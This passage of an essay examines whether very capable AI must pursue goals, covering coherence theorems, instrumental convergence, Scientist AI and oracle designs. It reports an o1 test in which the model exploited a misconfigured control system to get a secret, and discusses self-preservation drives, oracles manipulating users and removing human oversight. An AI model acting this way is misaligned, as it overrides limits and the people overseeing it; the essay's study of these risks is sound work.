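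That is a good reason to expect goals, but it comes from the training, and the theorem adds little to it. The full argument needs two premises. The first is that the system cares about outcomes, and the second is that a highly competent system that cares about outcomes is dangerous. Coherence is relevant to the second. Shah doesn't object to arguing for the first on other grounds, and he thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems. He has also written that progress in deep reinforcement learning made him more likely to expect powerful AI to be goal-directed, though it wasn't clear to him that such training produces goal-directed AI.

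### Preferences with gaps

Thornley disputes an earlier step in the argument. The usual claim is that certain theorems show that any agent we can't represent as an expected utility maximiser is liable to follow dominated strategies. Thornley examined the cited theorems and found that none establishes this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies, and the complete class theorem, which does, assumes complete and transitive preferences.

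Completeness is the doubtful condition. It requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent can choose between two options without doing either. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But if someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may not change that. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with such gaps violates completeness.

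There is a money pump aimed at these agents too. An agent starts with the egg and a dollar. It swaps them for the album, then swaps the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it has lost a dollar, and it definitely prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg without one.

Thornley points out that the agent can avoid this by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. This policy never requires it to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can reason backwards from the last one. So it can avoid exploitation without being an expected utility maximiser. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three conditions assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with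 incomplete preferences.

A critic could say that the agent now acts as if its preferences were complete. It gave up the egg and the dollar for the album and then kept the album, so it apparently values the album more. This may be a fair description of a single agent. But suppose a second copy of the agent starts with the album and a dollar. It may swap both for the egg and then refuse to trade the egg for the album alone. The first copy's choices imply that the album is worth more than the egg, and the second's imply the reverse, so no single utility function over the items fits both. Yet neither copy has lost money for nothing.

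In a discussion of Thornley's essay, Shah countered by proving that if nobody can pump money from an agent, its preferences can't be circular. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that ruling out circular preferences falls well short of showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. They agreed that anyone who argues for AI risk has to show separately that the AI will be goal-directed.

Thornley's argument also doesn't show that capable systems will lack goals. Someone who can't rank the egg and the album may still chase a burglar who takes either one. An agent with incomplete preferences could plan, persist and gather resources as effectively as any other.

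### Coherence as a pressure

Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, but Grace, who defends coherence arguments, thinks we should ask what is likely. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, Grace accepts that coherence does not logically require goal-directedness, but says coherent systems could still tend to be goal-directed.

Grace first distinguishes looking consistent from being consistent. In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership that includes morning classes they can't attend. If the mechanism that produces the program's choices really favours a better membership and more money, but weighs them differently from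 one comparison to the next, then the program is wasting money by its own standards and there is a reason to fix it. This is true even though an outsider could always invent a utility function that the program's behaviour maximises.

The program might revise its own preferences for that reason, if it can detect the conflict and change itself. Its makers might revise them to avoid the waste, or more consistent competitors might replace the program.

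She then argues that such revisions usually make a system more goal-directed. Suppose a system treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue balls, depending on how the question comes up. When revised, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing one exact sequence of trades. It will want roughly what it wanted before but waste less effort working against itself, just as a company gets more done by sticking to one plan than by going through three chief executives with different plans.

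Grace does not know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and notes that it has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. She also doubts that an incoherent agent must want to reform. In the A, B, C cycle, the agent preferred what it got in each swap to what it gave up, and the loss appears only when it compares where it finished with where it began. The argument also doesn't obviously apply to a system with nothing like preferences, except through its makers or competitors.

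So the pressure can strengthen goals that a system already has in some muddled form. That may well be important for systems trained as assistants, which have many half-consistent tendencies. The pressure gives much less reason to expect goals in a system that only predicts. How strong it is in practice is an empirical question, better answered by measuring how consistently actual models choose than by any theorem.

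### Two theses about agents

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues for what are probably the two most famous claims in this area, the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. On this view, an artificial agent could be extremely intelligent and care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating digits of pi.

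He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold complicated goals, and a highly intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also about what is possible in principle, so it doesn't imply that every combination of intelligence and goals is equally likely or equally easy to build.

Bostrom argues against the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is good and then do it. David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire would support his argument. But Bostrom needs only the weaker claim that an agent can have a standing desire that overrides whatever its beliefs would otherwise move it to do.

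But the thesis covers only what Bostrom calls "possible agents", so it would not apply to a superintelligence without final goals. Hume's view even counts against the idea that capability brings goals. If no amount of belief produces a desire, a system could learn about the world forever without coming to want anything.

The instrumental convergence thesis generalizes the argument that a capable system has a reason to stay in operation and gather resources. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue intermediate goals that serve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. One of these is keeping their present goals, because an agent judges any change by the goals it already has, as in Häggström's paperclip example. Bostrom gives exceptions here too. For instance, an agent might change its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain.

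Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", but Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an urge. He points out that people don't have a drive to fill in their tax returns, although most have good reasons to do it whatever their other goals.

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, has worked out a mathematical version of this argument for idealised agents. In a simple example, an agent stands at a junction and cares only about which room it ends up in. The left door leads to one room, and the right door leads to a corridor with three. We draw each room's value at random from the same distribution. Each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the best, so the best room is on the right three times out of four. For most sets of values, the agent should therefore take the door that keeps more options open. Turner's theorems extend this result to much more complicated environments, though the values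 we actually give a system may not resemble random draws.

The result assumes an agent like the one in the example, which knows the layout, cares about the room and picks the door accordingly. If a system only describes the rooms, even perfectly, the calculation can't be used to predict which door it will take. A robot that twitches at random doesn't look for more options, but one that tries to maximise its lifetime total of twitches might well want spare parts and a reliable supply of electricity.

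Even a superhuman system that pursues a goal may not pursue these intermediate goals. Strong chess programs would often play better with more memory, but they don't normally try to shut down other programs on the same computer to get it, because they search only over moves on the board. The instrumental convergence thesis therefore applies only to agents that understand what is worth acquiring and have options for acquiring it. For those agents, the thesis is quite convincing.

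### Wanting as a by-product of success

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, try to supply the missing premise in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue from what training does to a system rather than from a theorem about consistency.

The argument starts with how companies train models. They give a model a very large number of problems, and an automatic process adjusts the model's internal numbers to strengthen whatever led to success. A memorised routine is enough for easy problems, but hard ones contain unforeseen obstacles, so success depends on keeping track of the target, noticing that an approach has failed and finding another. These habits help with nearly every hard problem, whether in mathematics, software or biology. Training should therefore strengthen them in general, producing a system that steers persistently towards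 outcomes.

When Yudkowsky and Soares say that such a system "wants" things, they are describing its behaviour, much as people do when they take Dennett's intentional stance towards a chess program. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow objects that computers don't want anything, but this does not count against Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction about how the system would behave.

One of their examples is a 2024 security test in which OpenAI asked its o1 model to break into a program and retrieve a secret string of text. The program wasn't running because of a setup mistake, so the task should have been impossible. The model searched the network, found a misconfigured control system and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the secret. Nobody had taught it that particular method, but it had learned to keep looking for ways to complete a task.

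Most of this seems plausible. The weakest step is inferring from a system's persistence within a task that it has lasting aims of its own. One model could take its target from the instructions, pursue it stubbornly and drop it when the task ends. Another could have a lasting aim and solve the tasks because doing so serves that aim. If both solve the same problems, training rewards them equally, so their success gives no reason to expect the second kind of model rather than the first. In the o1 example, the model used an unexpected method to get exactly what the testers had asked for.

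Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the same reward doesn't guarantee the obedient model either. They think training gives developers very little control over what goals a system ends up pursuing. They compare training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who enjoy ice cream and use contraception. The analogy shows that selection can produce lasting aims that differ from what it selected for. It is weaker evidence that this usually happens, because developers can give a model written instructions and check whether it follows them, and evolution has no equivalent.

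The step is easier to accept for longer tasks. If a model spends a year running a laboratory, most of the reasoning about self-preservation and resources applies even if its aim lasts only as long as the task. Whether the aim outlasts the task matters much more when the task is a ten-minute problem. Training on year-long projects might therefore produce something close to what Yudkowsky and Soares describe, even if the aim always came from the instructions.

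This argument is a causal prediction, so experiments can provide evidence against it. It applies only to systems that developers train in this way. If someone reached superhuman performance by training a model purely to make accurate forecasts, the argument would be much weaker.

### From goals to world models, but not back

Solving hard problems also takes knowledge of how the world works. In *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), Richens and colleagues prove that any agent that can reach a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. This model consists of the probabilities of what will happen next after each action. The better the agent performs and the longer the goals it can handle, the more accurate the model must be.

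The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose that pulling a lever sometimes opens a door, and we want to know how often the agent expects this to happen. We ask it to pull the lever 100 times and let it choose between two goals, having the door open at most r times or having it open more than r times. The agent's first move shows which goal it has chosen. When r is 10, a competent agent aims for "more than r", and when r is 95, it aims for "at most r". If it switches at around 70, its choices imply that it expects the door to open about 70% of the time. We can recover the whole model by repeating this for every action and situation, without ever asking the agent to predict anything.

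The theorem assumes a simplified world with fixed rules and a finite number of situations, all fully visible to the agent. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent that looks only one step ahead need not have such a model, so the result depends on goals that take several steps.

The theorem does not imply its converse, that a system with an excellent model of the world must be an agent. A model predicts what would happen after each action, but it doesn't determine which action to take. Three people could have exactly the same model of the door and its lever, yet one will pull the lever to open the door, another will leave it alone to keep the door shut, and a technician who is recording how the mechanism behaves may not care either way.

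Even the agents in the theorem don't need goals of their own, because they pursue each goal the experimenter gives them. Richens and colleagues thus show what a system needs to carry out long assignments, but they leave open whether it would do anything without an assignment.

The theorem does count against the hope that we could build a system that is good at long and varied tasks but ignorant of how the world works. A model of the world isn't an agent, but adding a short loop may be enough to turn it into one, as with the predictor in the coin and slide games.

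### Can a narrow system acquire broad goals?

Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg think a machine could not gain new desires just by improving its beliefs. In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, they compare beliefs to a map and desires to destinations. Improving the map helps us reach a destination but can't give us one.

Jebari and Lundborg call a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many different situations. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive because it can lead to different desires in different places. If the rabbit believes there is salad nearby, for example, it will want to eat the salad. AlphaZero, which taught itself to play chess at a superhuman level, has only the desire to get the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. If it had the broader desire to win chess matches, they argue, it would try to persuade people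 to play against it.

I can check my belief that it is raining by looking out of the window, but nothing I see there can make me want rain unless I already want something that rain would help with. From this difference between beliefs and desires, Jebari and Lundborg infer that an agent can derive new desires only from desires it already has, and that the new ones can't be more productive than the old. AlphaZero's desire to win may produce a desire to move a particular pawn, but never a desire to make paperclips. On their view, a narrow agent therefore can't turn itself into a general one, however intelligent it becomes.

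Jebari and Lundborg separate this from a case in which developers build a general agent by mistake. Their example is Iron Ore AI, a machine that has the broad desire to produce pig iron and isn't very intelligent at first. As it learns, it discovers that there is ore under people's homes. They think it unlikely that anyone would build such a machine without meaning to, but don't argue for this in detail.

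Ngo's reply starts with their use of "intelligence", which allows a system to be superintelligent with respect to its own desires, however narrow. Ngo objects that a rock could then be superintelligent if it desired to behave like a rock. Legg and Hutter's definition avoids this problem because it measures success across a wide range of goals.

Ngo's more serious objection is that the argument leads to a regress, because if desires come only from earlier desires, nothing explains the first one. He answers that an agent can acquire a desire in two ways. It can work out that something would help it get what it already wants, which is the only way Jebari and Lundborg consider. But something can also change the agent itself. For example, a model that learns the video game StarCraft starts with random internal numbers and no desires. Training adjusts the numbers, and the model ends up trying to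 win without having reasoned from one desire to another.

Jebari and Lundborg could say that the training process is an outside influence, like a programmer, so the machine still hasn't become an agent by itself. They similarly describe evolution as an external force that gave animals general desires over billions of years. Ngo replies that this depends on whether we count the model and its training process as two things or as a single system that modifies itself. Either way, a general agent may appear at the end of a process that began without one.

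Ngo's argument is stronger, because a laboratory that runs the training process could still end up with a general agent it didn't plan to build, whether we call that process internal or external. Jebari and Lundborg's examples are also dated. A robot vacuum cleaner that turns in a random direction when it hits something has at most a very unproductive desire, but a language model that takes instructions in ordinary words can be given an aim as broad as "find a drug candidate" and derive different intermediate aims in different situations, which is what Jebari and Lundborg mean by a productive desire.

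Their argument still supports the narrower claim that playing more games will not give a chess program the goal of making paperclips if it receives no further training or new instructions. It does not offer the same reassurance about systems that a laboratory keeps training on new and broader tasks.

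## Could a system be superintelligent without pursuing goals?

A system could probably be superintelligent without pursuing goals, at least in principle. It could answer very hard questions without having any goals of its own. Keeping it that way once people use it is difficult, because its answers change the world and the people asking have their own goals.

### Tools, oracles, genies and sovereigns

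Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for what he called tool AI in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His main example was Google Maps, which plans routes much better than most people do. An agent and a tool both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, but the agent then performs that action, while the tool shows a person the calculation, the likely effects and the next-best options. The person may ignore it. Nothing in Google Maps scores whether a driver takes the suggested route, so tricking the driver into taking it would not improve any score.

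The example is an easy case because a driver can judge a route at a glance. Nobody could judge a ten-thousand-step plan for treating a cancer that way. The software would have to select what to show, and its developers would probably improve the display by keeping whatever users approved of. They would then be training the software on its effects on people, even though a person still took every action.

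In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished four kinds of system. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad, long-term objectives in the world. A tool is software not designed to pursue goals (Drexler's services are a similar idea). Given a disease to work on, an oracle might name a promising molecule, and a genie might make and test it. A sovereign with a mandate to improve health might decide for itself which disease to cure.

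The word "oracle" describes what a system can output, so an oracle may or may not have goals. Bengio and colleagues describe the older research on oracles as an attempt to contain a fully formed superintelligence. They would rather train a system that is very unlikely to develop preferences. Bostrom thought even an untrustworthy oracle could be useful if people asked only for answers that are hard to find and easy to check, such as the factors of a large number. Few questions about medicine or policy have such answers.

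Bostrom also doubted that tools would be safe just because they lacked goals, since a powerful search can find solutions that nobody expected. In one experiment he describes, researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The winning circuit used its wiring as a radio aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. The algorithm had no goals, but it still exploited something the researchers had left out of their specification. A search over plans for curing a disease could do the same, with much worse results.

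He also worried that a powerful enough search might produce a planner inside the software. This was speculative in 2014 but is less so now, because training a neural network is itself a search, and such training produced the StarCraft player in Ngo's reply to Jebari and Lundborg.

### Predictors that depict agents

Large language models don't fit well into Bostrom's four categories. Developers first train such a model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Janus, a pseudonymous writer, argued in *Simulators* (2022) that the result is best understood as a simulator, and the characters in its text as "simulacra". The laws of physics give rise to chess players but have no goal of winning at chess. Similarly, a model that only predicts could depict agents with any objective, as skilfully as its abilities allow, without having that objective itself.

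Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds made a similar case in *Role play with large language models* (2023), using the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it thinks of an object and then answers questions about it truthfully. A model can play the part of such a person and answer every question without having settled on an object. If the user regenerates the final answer several times, the model may name a different object each time, all of them consistent with its earlier replies.

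This is a good reason not to take a model's statements about its wishes at face value, but it offers little reassurance about safety. As Shanahan and colleagues recognised, a model that plays a character bent on survival can do real damage if it has access to real tools. Bengio and colleagues add that the goal need not appear in the prompt, because the model may infer what goal the likely writer of the text would have and produce text that serves it. Imitation also does not limit the system to human ability, because the model learns from millions of writers, and developers can run many copies that exchange information very quickly.

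Further training with reinforcement learning changes what the developers select for. In the original training, they minimise

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where each x is a word in a text that somebody has already written. A bad prediction on page one does not change page two, so the model gains nothing by steering the story towards an ending that is easier to predict. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text y itself, and the developers strengthen whatever raises the expected reward R(y). An early sentence can now earn credit for what it leads to later. If the reward depends on whether a program runs or a user is pleased, training selects outputs for their effects.

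Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, p₀. The best possible result is then

$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.5, an answer that earns one more point of reward than another gains on it by a factor of about 7.4. This formula suggests a compromise between the two pictures. The trained model is still a distribution over texts, as Janus said, but training has tilted it towards texts that achieve something. With a light tilt it may still be natural to speak of a simulator. After long training on tasks that take many steps, the description matters less, because the character that reliably gets things done is the one users will meet.

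Going back to pure text prediction would not solve the problem either. An excellent text predictor estimates what people would write, which often differs from what is true. Bengio and colleagues consider a prompt that tells a model to make only true statements. Some people given that instruction still lie or make mistakes, so a perfectly calibrated predictor would sometimes do the same.

### How Scientist AI would work

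Scientist AI is an attempt to keep the prediction and get rid of the imitation. It has two parts, a world model that generates theories to explain the data and an inference machine that answers questions using those theories. The theories are statements in ordinary or formal language about what causes what. The world model should give each theory T a probability that depends on its length ℓ in bits and on how well it predicts the data D:

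$$P(T \mid D) \propto 2^{-\ell(T)}\, P(D \mid T)$$

A user asks for the probability of an answer Y to a question X. The inference machine should return the average over all theories, weighted by their probabilities:

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\, P(Y \mid X, T)$$

Suppose only two theories about a new drug survive. Theory A takes 20 bits to write down and theory B takes 23, so A starts with an advantage of 8 to 1. But the laboratory results are four times as probable under B, which reduces A's advantage to 2 to 1. The chance that the drug causes liver damage is 1% under A and 40% under B, so the weighted average is 14%. A system that kept only the more probable theory would have reported 1%, and a hospital might have gone ahead with the drug.

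Bengio and colleagues separate the world model from the inference machine because describing how something works is often much easier than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large neural network. Programs became superhuman at Go by using the rules to generate practice games. The world model could similarly generate artificial examples for training the inference machine, which would then need less real-world data.

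Bengio and colleagues' design restricts the system's goals, memory and means of action. The training objective depends only on a fixed set of data and the starting assumptions about theories, so the system can improve its score only by changing its own parameters, whereas a reinforcement learner that acts in the world can improve its score by changing the world. Each question goes to a fresh copy of the system with no record of earlier questions, so it has nowhere to store a plan. The system can output only probabilities. The design restricts both goals and means of action, rather than just one, because each is a matter of degree.

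The memory restriction is probably the easiest to get around, because a long question can include a lot of history. Bengio and colleagues accept that a hidden agent might work out its situation from the wording of a question. They suggest omitting any mention of the AI from the question, or stipulating that the AI is cut off from the world.

They also claim that the system would become safer with more computation. They have in mind training methods such as generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which learn to produce each object with a probability proportional to a given score. If the score is a theory's prior probability multiplied by its fit to the data, a network with exactly zero training error has reproduced the correct probabilities. There is only one such solution, so more computation should bring the network closer to it. In contrast, more computation can help reward-seeking systems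 find new ways to cheat.

The network converges on the best conclusion from its data and starting assumptions, but those assumptions may be false, and more computation can't supply a missing observation. Convergence is also guaranteed only with unlimited computation. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to finding all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. Searchers can measure the height where they stand and make educated guesses about other places, but they can't know that no higher peak remains. Researchers have so far tried these methods only on specialised problems with short theories.

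Bengio and colleagues think a theory is unlikely to contain a hidden agenda, because instructions for an agent would make the theory longer, and ten extra bits reduce its prior probability by a factor of 1,024. But they say the threat needs more research. I expect the penalty for length to be smaller for a theory of the whole human world, which has to describe agents anyway and might need only a few extra bits to repurpose one.

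### What LawZero has published

In 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop Scientist AI. Its main publication so far is the 2026 paper on the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents that paper as a formal safety case.

The paper defines two ideas from the original proposal more precisely. One is contextualisation, which records who said something separately from whether it is true. For example, the training data might record that the Flat Earth Society's website said in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The Predictor would have to explain why the society said so, but could give the claim itself a probability close to zero. The other is consequence invariance, which forbids developers from ever rewarding, ranking or selecting a Predictor based on what happens after people use its answers. They can't even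 choose between two saved versions by checking which one forecast better after release.

The central theorem is about the chance that training nevertheless produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it, with a safety filter in place, would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. Bengio and colleagues prove that

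$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \leq C \times R$$

We sort randomly initialised Predictors into groups whose members have nearly the same training error. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

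The proof is short once we grant that C exists, so the argument depends on whether C and R are both small. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because nothing in the training favors harm, and R to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a filter for a mental-health chatbot would have to approve 100 harmful messages to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10 to the power −20,000.

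They offer that figure only as an illustration. The theorem does not assume independence, but the example depends almost entirely on it. A Predictor with a single false belief, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, might approve all 10,000 messages. If one in a thousand Predictors in some group had that belief, R would be at least one in a thousand. Nobody can calculate R or C directly. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous Predictors among those with similar training errors, and note that this could refute the claim that R is small but could not establish it.

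Much of the engineering also remains to be done. The paper lists what contextualisation must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. Developers would have to train the Predictor from scratch, because an existing language model would have absorbed human goals along with human knowledge. The 2025 proposal does include a short-term version, a safety filter made by adapting an existing model. LawZero also lists a non-technical overview and an experiment on open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Those models could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, often with perfect accuracy, which bears on whether a model can tell that it is in training. These publications describe a design and argue for it, but they don't report a trained Scientist AI whose forecasts outsiders could check.

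### A forecast that causes a bank run

Even a system without goals can influence what it predicts. Suppose people ask a trusted predictor for the probability of a run on a bank. If it publishes nothing, the probability is 0.3. Publishing a forecast below 0.8 makes depositors nervous and raises the probability to 0.6. Publishing a forecast of 0.8 or more starts a panic and raises it to 0.95.

Two announcements are then self-consistent. If the predictor announces 0.6, the probability is 0.6, and if it announces 0.95, the probability is 0.95. Both are honest. A common way to score forecasts is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is better. When the announcement q matches the true probability, the expected loss is

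$$-\big[q \ln q + (1-q)\ln(1-q)\big]$$

This comes to about 0.67 at 0.6 and 0.20 at 0.95. No other announcement does better than 0.95, so training that rewards realised accuracy favours the forecast that makes the bank run nearly certain. This can happen even if the predictor has no interest in banks, because near-certain outcomes are easier to predict and the forecast here can bring one about.

Bengio and colleagues recognise that several predictions may each be correct if the system makes them, which would leave even a pure predictor free to choose among them. Consequence invariance removes the pressure towards 0.95 but doesn't determine which prediction to announce. In the 2026 design, the Predictor estimates the probability of a run for each possible announcement, treating the announcement as an outside intervention. Separate code then chooses among the self-consistent announcements by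 a rule that people can inspect. For example, a rule that prefers the announcement with the least predicted harm would select 0.6.

The safety filter might go further and publish nothing. It compares the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1−p)), with and without the answer. If the answer raises the probability of harm from 0.3 to 0.6, the log-odds rise by about 1.25, so a filter with a limit of 1 would withhold the forecast. Depositors would be better off as a group, but nobody would get the forecast they asked for.

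Sometimes no forecast would stay accurate once announced. Suppose the government will guarantee all deposits if the forecast probability of a bank run reaches 0.5, and will otherwise do nothing. The probability of a run is 0.1 with the guarantee and 0.7 without it. Bengio and colleagues say that the code can then pick the forecast closest to the probability that would result from announcing it. Among whole percentages, that is 0.49, which misses by 0.21. But 0.49 doesn't trigger the guarantee, so the run probably happens. Announcing 0.5 would be less accurate but would probably prevent the run. Choosing between these forecasts means choosing which outcome to bring about, and calling the system a predictor doesn't settle that choice. The design's advantage is that people can read and challenge the code that makes it.

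### Questions about worlds that the answer does not reach

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a different remedy in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017). A random process occasionally erases their counterfactual oracle's answer before anyone reads it. An automatic system scores only the erased answers, once the outcome is known. The oracle therefore does best by predicting what will happen if nobody sees its answer, and it can't raise its score by manipulating readers.

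For the bank, the counterfactual oracle would give a probability of 0.3, which is useful to a regulator who keeps it secret. If the regulator publishes it, the probability rises to 0.6 and the forecast is wrong about what will actually happen. The method also erases some answers before users can read them, and a forecast about the next decade takes a decade to score. It works less well if many oracles are in use, because hiding one oracle's answer doesn't hide published answers from the others.

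Scientist AI could answer a similar question without erasing anything, because a user can ask what would happen if its output had no influence. But Bengio and colleagues point out that the answer may be mathematically undefined. A conditional probability is one probability divided by another, and both are zero if the imagined situation contradicts what the system knows. Any answer would then satisfy the training objective, which restores the freedom that the question was supposed to remove. They suggest rejecting questions with impossible or extremely improbable premises, and using another copy of the system to judge whether releasing an answer would do harm. Rejecting such questions would prevent users from asking about some of the stranger situations in which they might most want help.

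### When the actions are text

Genewein and colleagues take up the general issue under the heading "Does AGI have to be 'agentic'?" They answer that it is possible in theory to separate high-level capability from agency, and cite oracles and Scientist AI as examples. They also mention myopic AI, which optimises only for the near future and so has less reason to gather resources. (Myopia wouldn't help the bank, since 0.95 wins on a single forecast.)

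They then qualify the answer heavily. They write that an oracle that interacts with a persistent world is an agent whose actions are text. It has less control than a robot and can do less at a time. But if its goal is to minimise future prediction errors, it has an incentive to make the world more predictable and to manipulate users into asking easier questions.

I don't think this contradicts Bengio and colleagues, though it appears to. Genewein and colleagues use "agent" broadly, much as Legg and Hutter do, for anything whose outputs affect what it encounters next. An oracle has some means to act through the text it produces, but whether it is also goal-directed depends on how people select it. The incentive Genewein and colleagues describe arises only if future errors count in that selection, which they don't for a predictor trained on a fixed set of data.

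In practice, it is unclear whether anyone would keep to that rule. Even if a developer left all user feedback out of training, customers could still choose between competing predictors by their track records. A predictor that always announces the self-consistent forecast nearest to certainty will have the best record on cases like the bank and attract the most customers. The market then selects for realised accuracy, which no requirement on a training run can prevent.

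### Dangers that need no goals

People could still use a system without goals to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues expect that someone could use Scientist AI to design biological weapons or to write propaganda tailored to particular voters. They propose having another copy of the system estimate the probability of harm and block risky answers, but they stress that technical measures aren't enough without laws and international agreements. LawZero excludes deliberate misuse and one-off honest mistakes from its safety case.

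A user who means no harm can also get a harmful plan. Suppose someone asks what a company that came to dominate its industry probably did. Say that 99% of companies compete fairly and 1% of those succeed, while the other 1% sabotage their rivals and 90% of those succeed. About 48% of the successful companies then used sabotage, so an honest predictor will recommend sabotage almost half the time if the user treats its answer as advice. Asking about success selects for whatever works, much as reward would, even though the predictor has no preference for sabotage. Bengio and colleagues raise this problem for requests for action plans, where sampling the most probable plans might mimic maximising reward.

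Users can also add the loop that turns a predictor into an agent. AISafety.info, an introductory guide to the field, notes that people already build software for this, and they have commercial reasons to, since waiting for human approval is slow. A company that offers its predictor only through its own servers can watch for such loops and cut them off, but it loses that ability if it releases the model for others to run or somebody steals a copy.

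## If agency is optional, why are the strongest systems built as agents?

Companies build their strongest systems as agents mainly because customers want work done, and will pay more for a system that does the work than for one that describes it. Customers would have this preference even if a system without goals could think just as well, so it doesn't show that capability requires agency. Another argument, that acting makes a system better at thinking, does concern capability.

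The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made both arguments in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). People often cite them together, but the evidence for the first is much better.

### The cost of waiting for a person

The economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. Suppose a person takes a share h of the total time, and the computer doing the rest becomes k times faster. Then

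$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k}$$

Suppose a computer needs an hour to design a molecule and a chemist needs an hour to approve it. Here h is 0.5, so even an infinitely fast computer would only double the speed of the process. If the computer becomes 100 times faster, the job takes 60.6 minutes, and the chemist accounts for 60 of them. Removing the approval step would have halved the original time, but now it would make the process about 100 times faster, so the temptation to remove it grows as the computer improves.

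People may also stop being useful for checking an AI's work. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, but later they mostly picked among the program's suggestions. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong square.

By the same arithmetic, an agent has little advantage over a tool when the rest of the work is slow. If the molecule goes on to a two-year clinical trial, the chemist's hour is less than a hundredth of one percent of the total time, and removing it saves almost nothing. The economic argument for agents is therefore strong for share trading and programming and weak for work that is slow for other reasons. Drexler expected narrow tools to win economically despite the advantages of agency.

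*Tools want to become agents* gives a version of this argument that doesn't depend on competition. A user asks a tool for the best plan that uses only the resources the user controls. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be the most powerful thing the user owns, so the paper concludes that the best plan may be to turn it into an agent. The user would still have to accept the plan, but an honest tool could well recommend it.

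### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern's second argument is that a system learns more from data it chooses than from data it is given. Suppose a drug becomes toxic at some dose between 0 and 1, and each experiment shows only whether one dose is toxic. If the doses are picked at random, locating the threshold to within 0.001 takes roughly 1,000 experiments. A system that always tests the midpoint of the remaining range needs 10, because each result halves the range.

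Gwern finds the same advantage at every level of a neural network. A network can choose which parts of an input to focus on and how long to keep computing. During training, it can choose which examples to learn from, and another program can choose its design. Outside the computer, it can choose experiments. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, first learned to predict moves in recorded human games, which brought it to a professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which led to positions that had never come up in human games.

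Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match a tool. An agent can choose not to act, so it does as well as the tool when actions are useless and better when they help. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. It also allows for a tie, and Gwern accepts that someone could believe the two are equally intelligent. He concedes that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train.

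Most of these examples involve very little agency. A one-line rule can pick the midpoint dose, and a network that concentrates on part of a photograph isn't trying to change anything outside itself. AlphaGo needed to act while it was learning, but the finished program could just show good moves to a human player. So the argument gives a good reason to let systems act during training and research, within whatever limits the task allows, but a much weaker reason to expect that a very capable system must have broad or lasting goals.

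The years after 2016 also fit the argument poorly, since the largest gains came from training ever bigger models to predict a fixed collection of text. Reinforcement learning has since become much more important. Genewein and colleagues suggest that when developers run short of good data, they may be able to make up the shortfall with data that agents generate by interacting with simulations and the real world. If they are right, Gwern's second argument will matter more in the next few years than it did in the last ten.

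### One model, two harnesses

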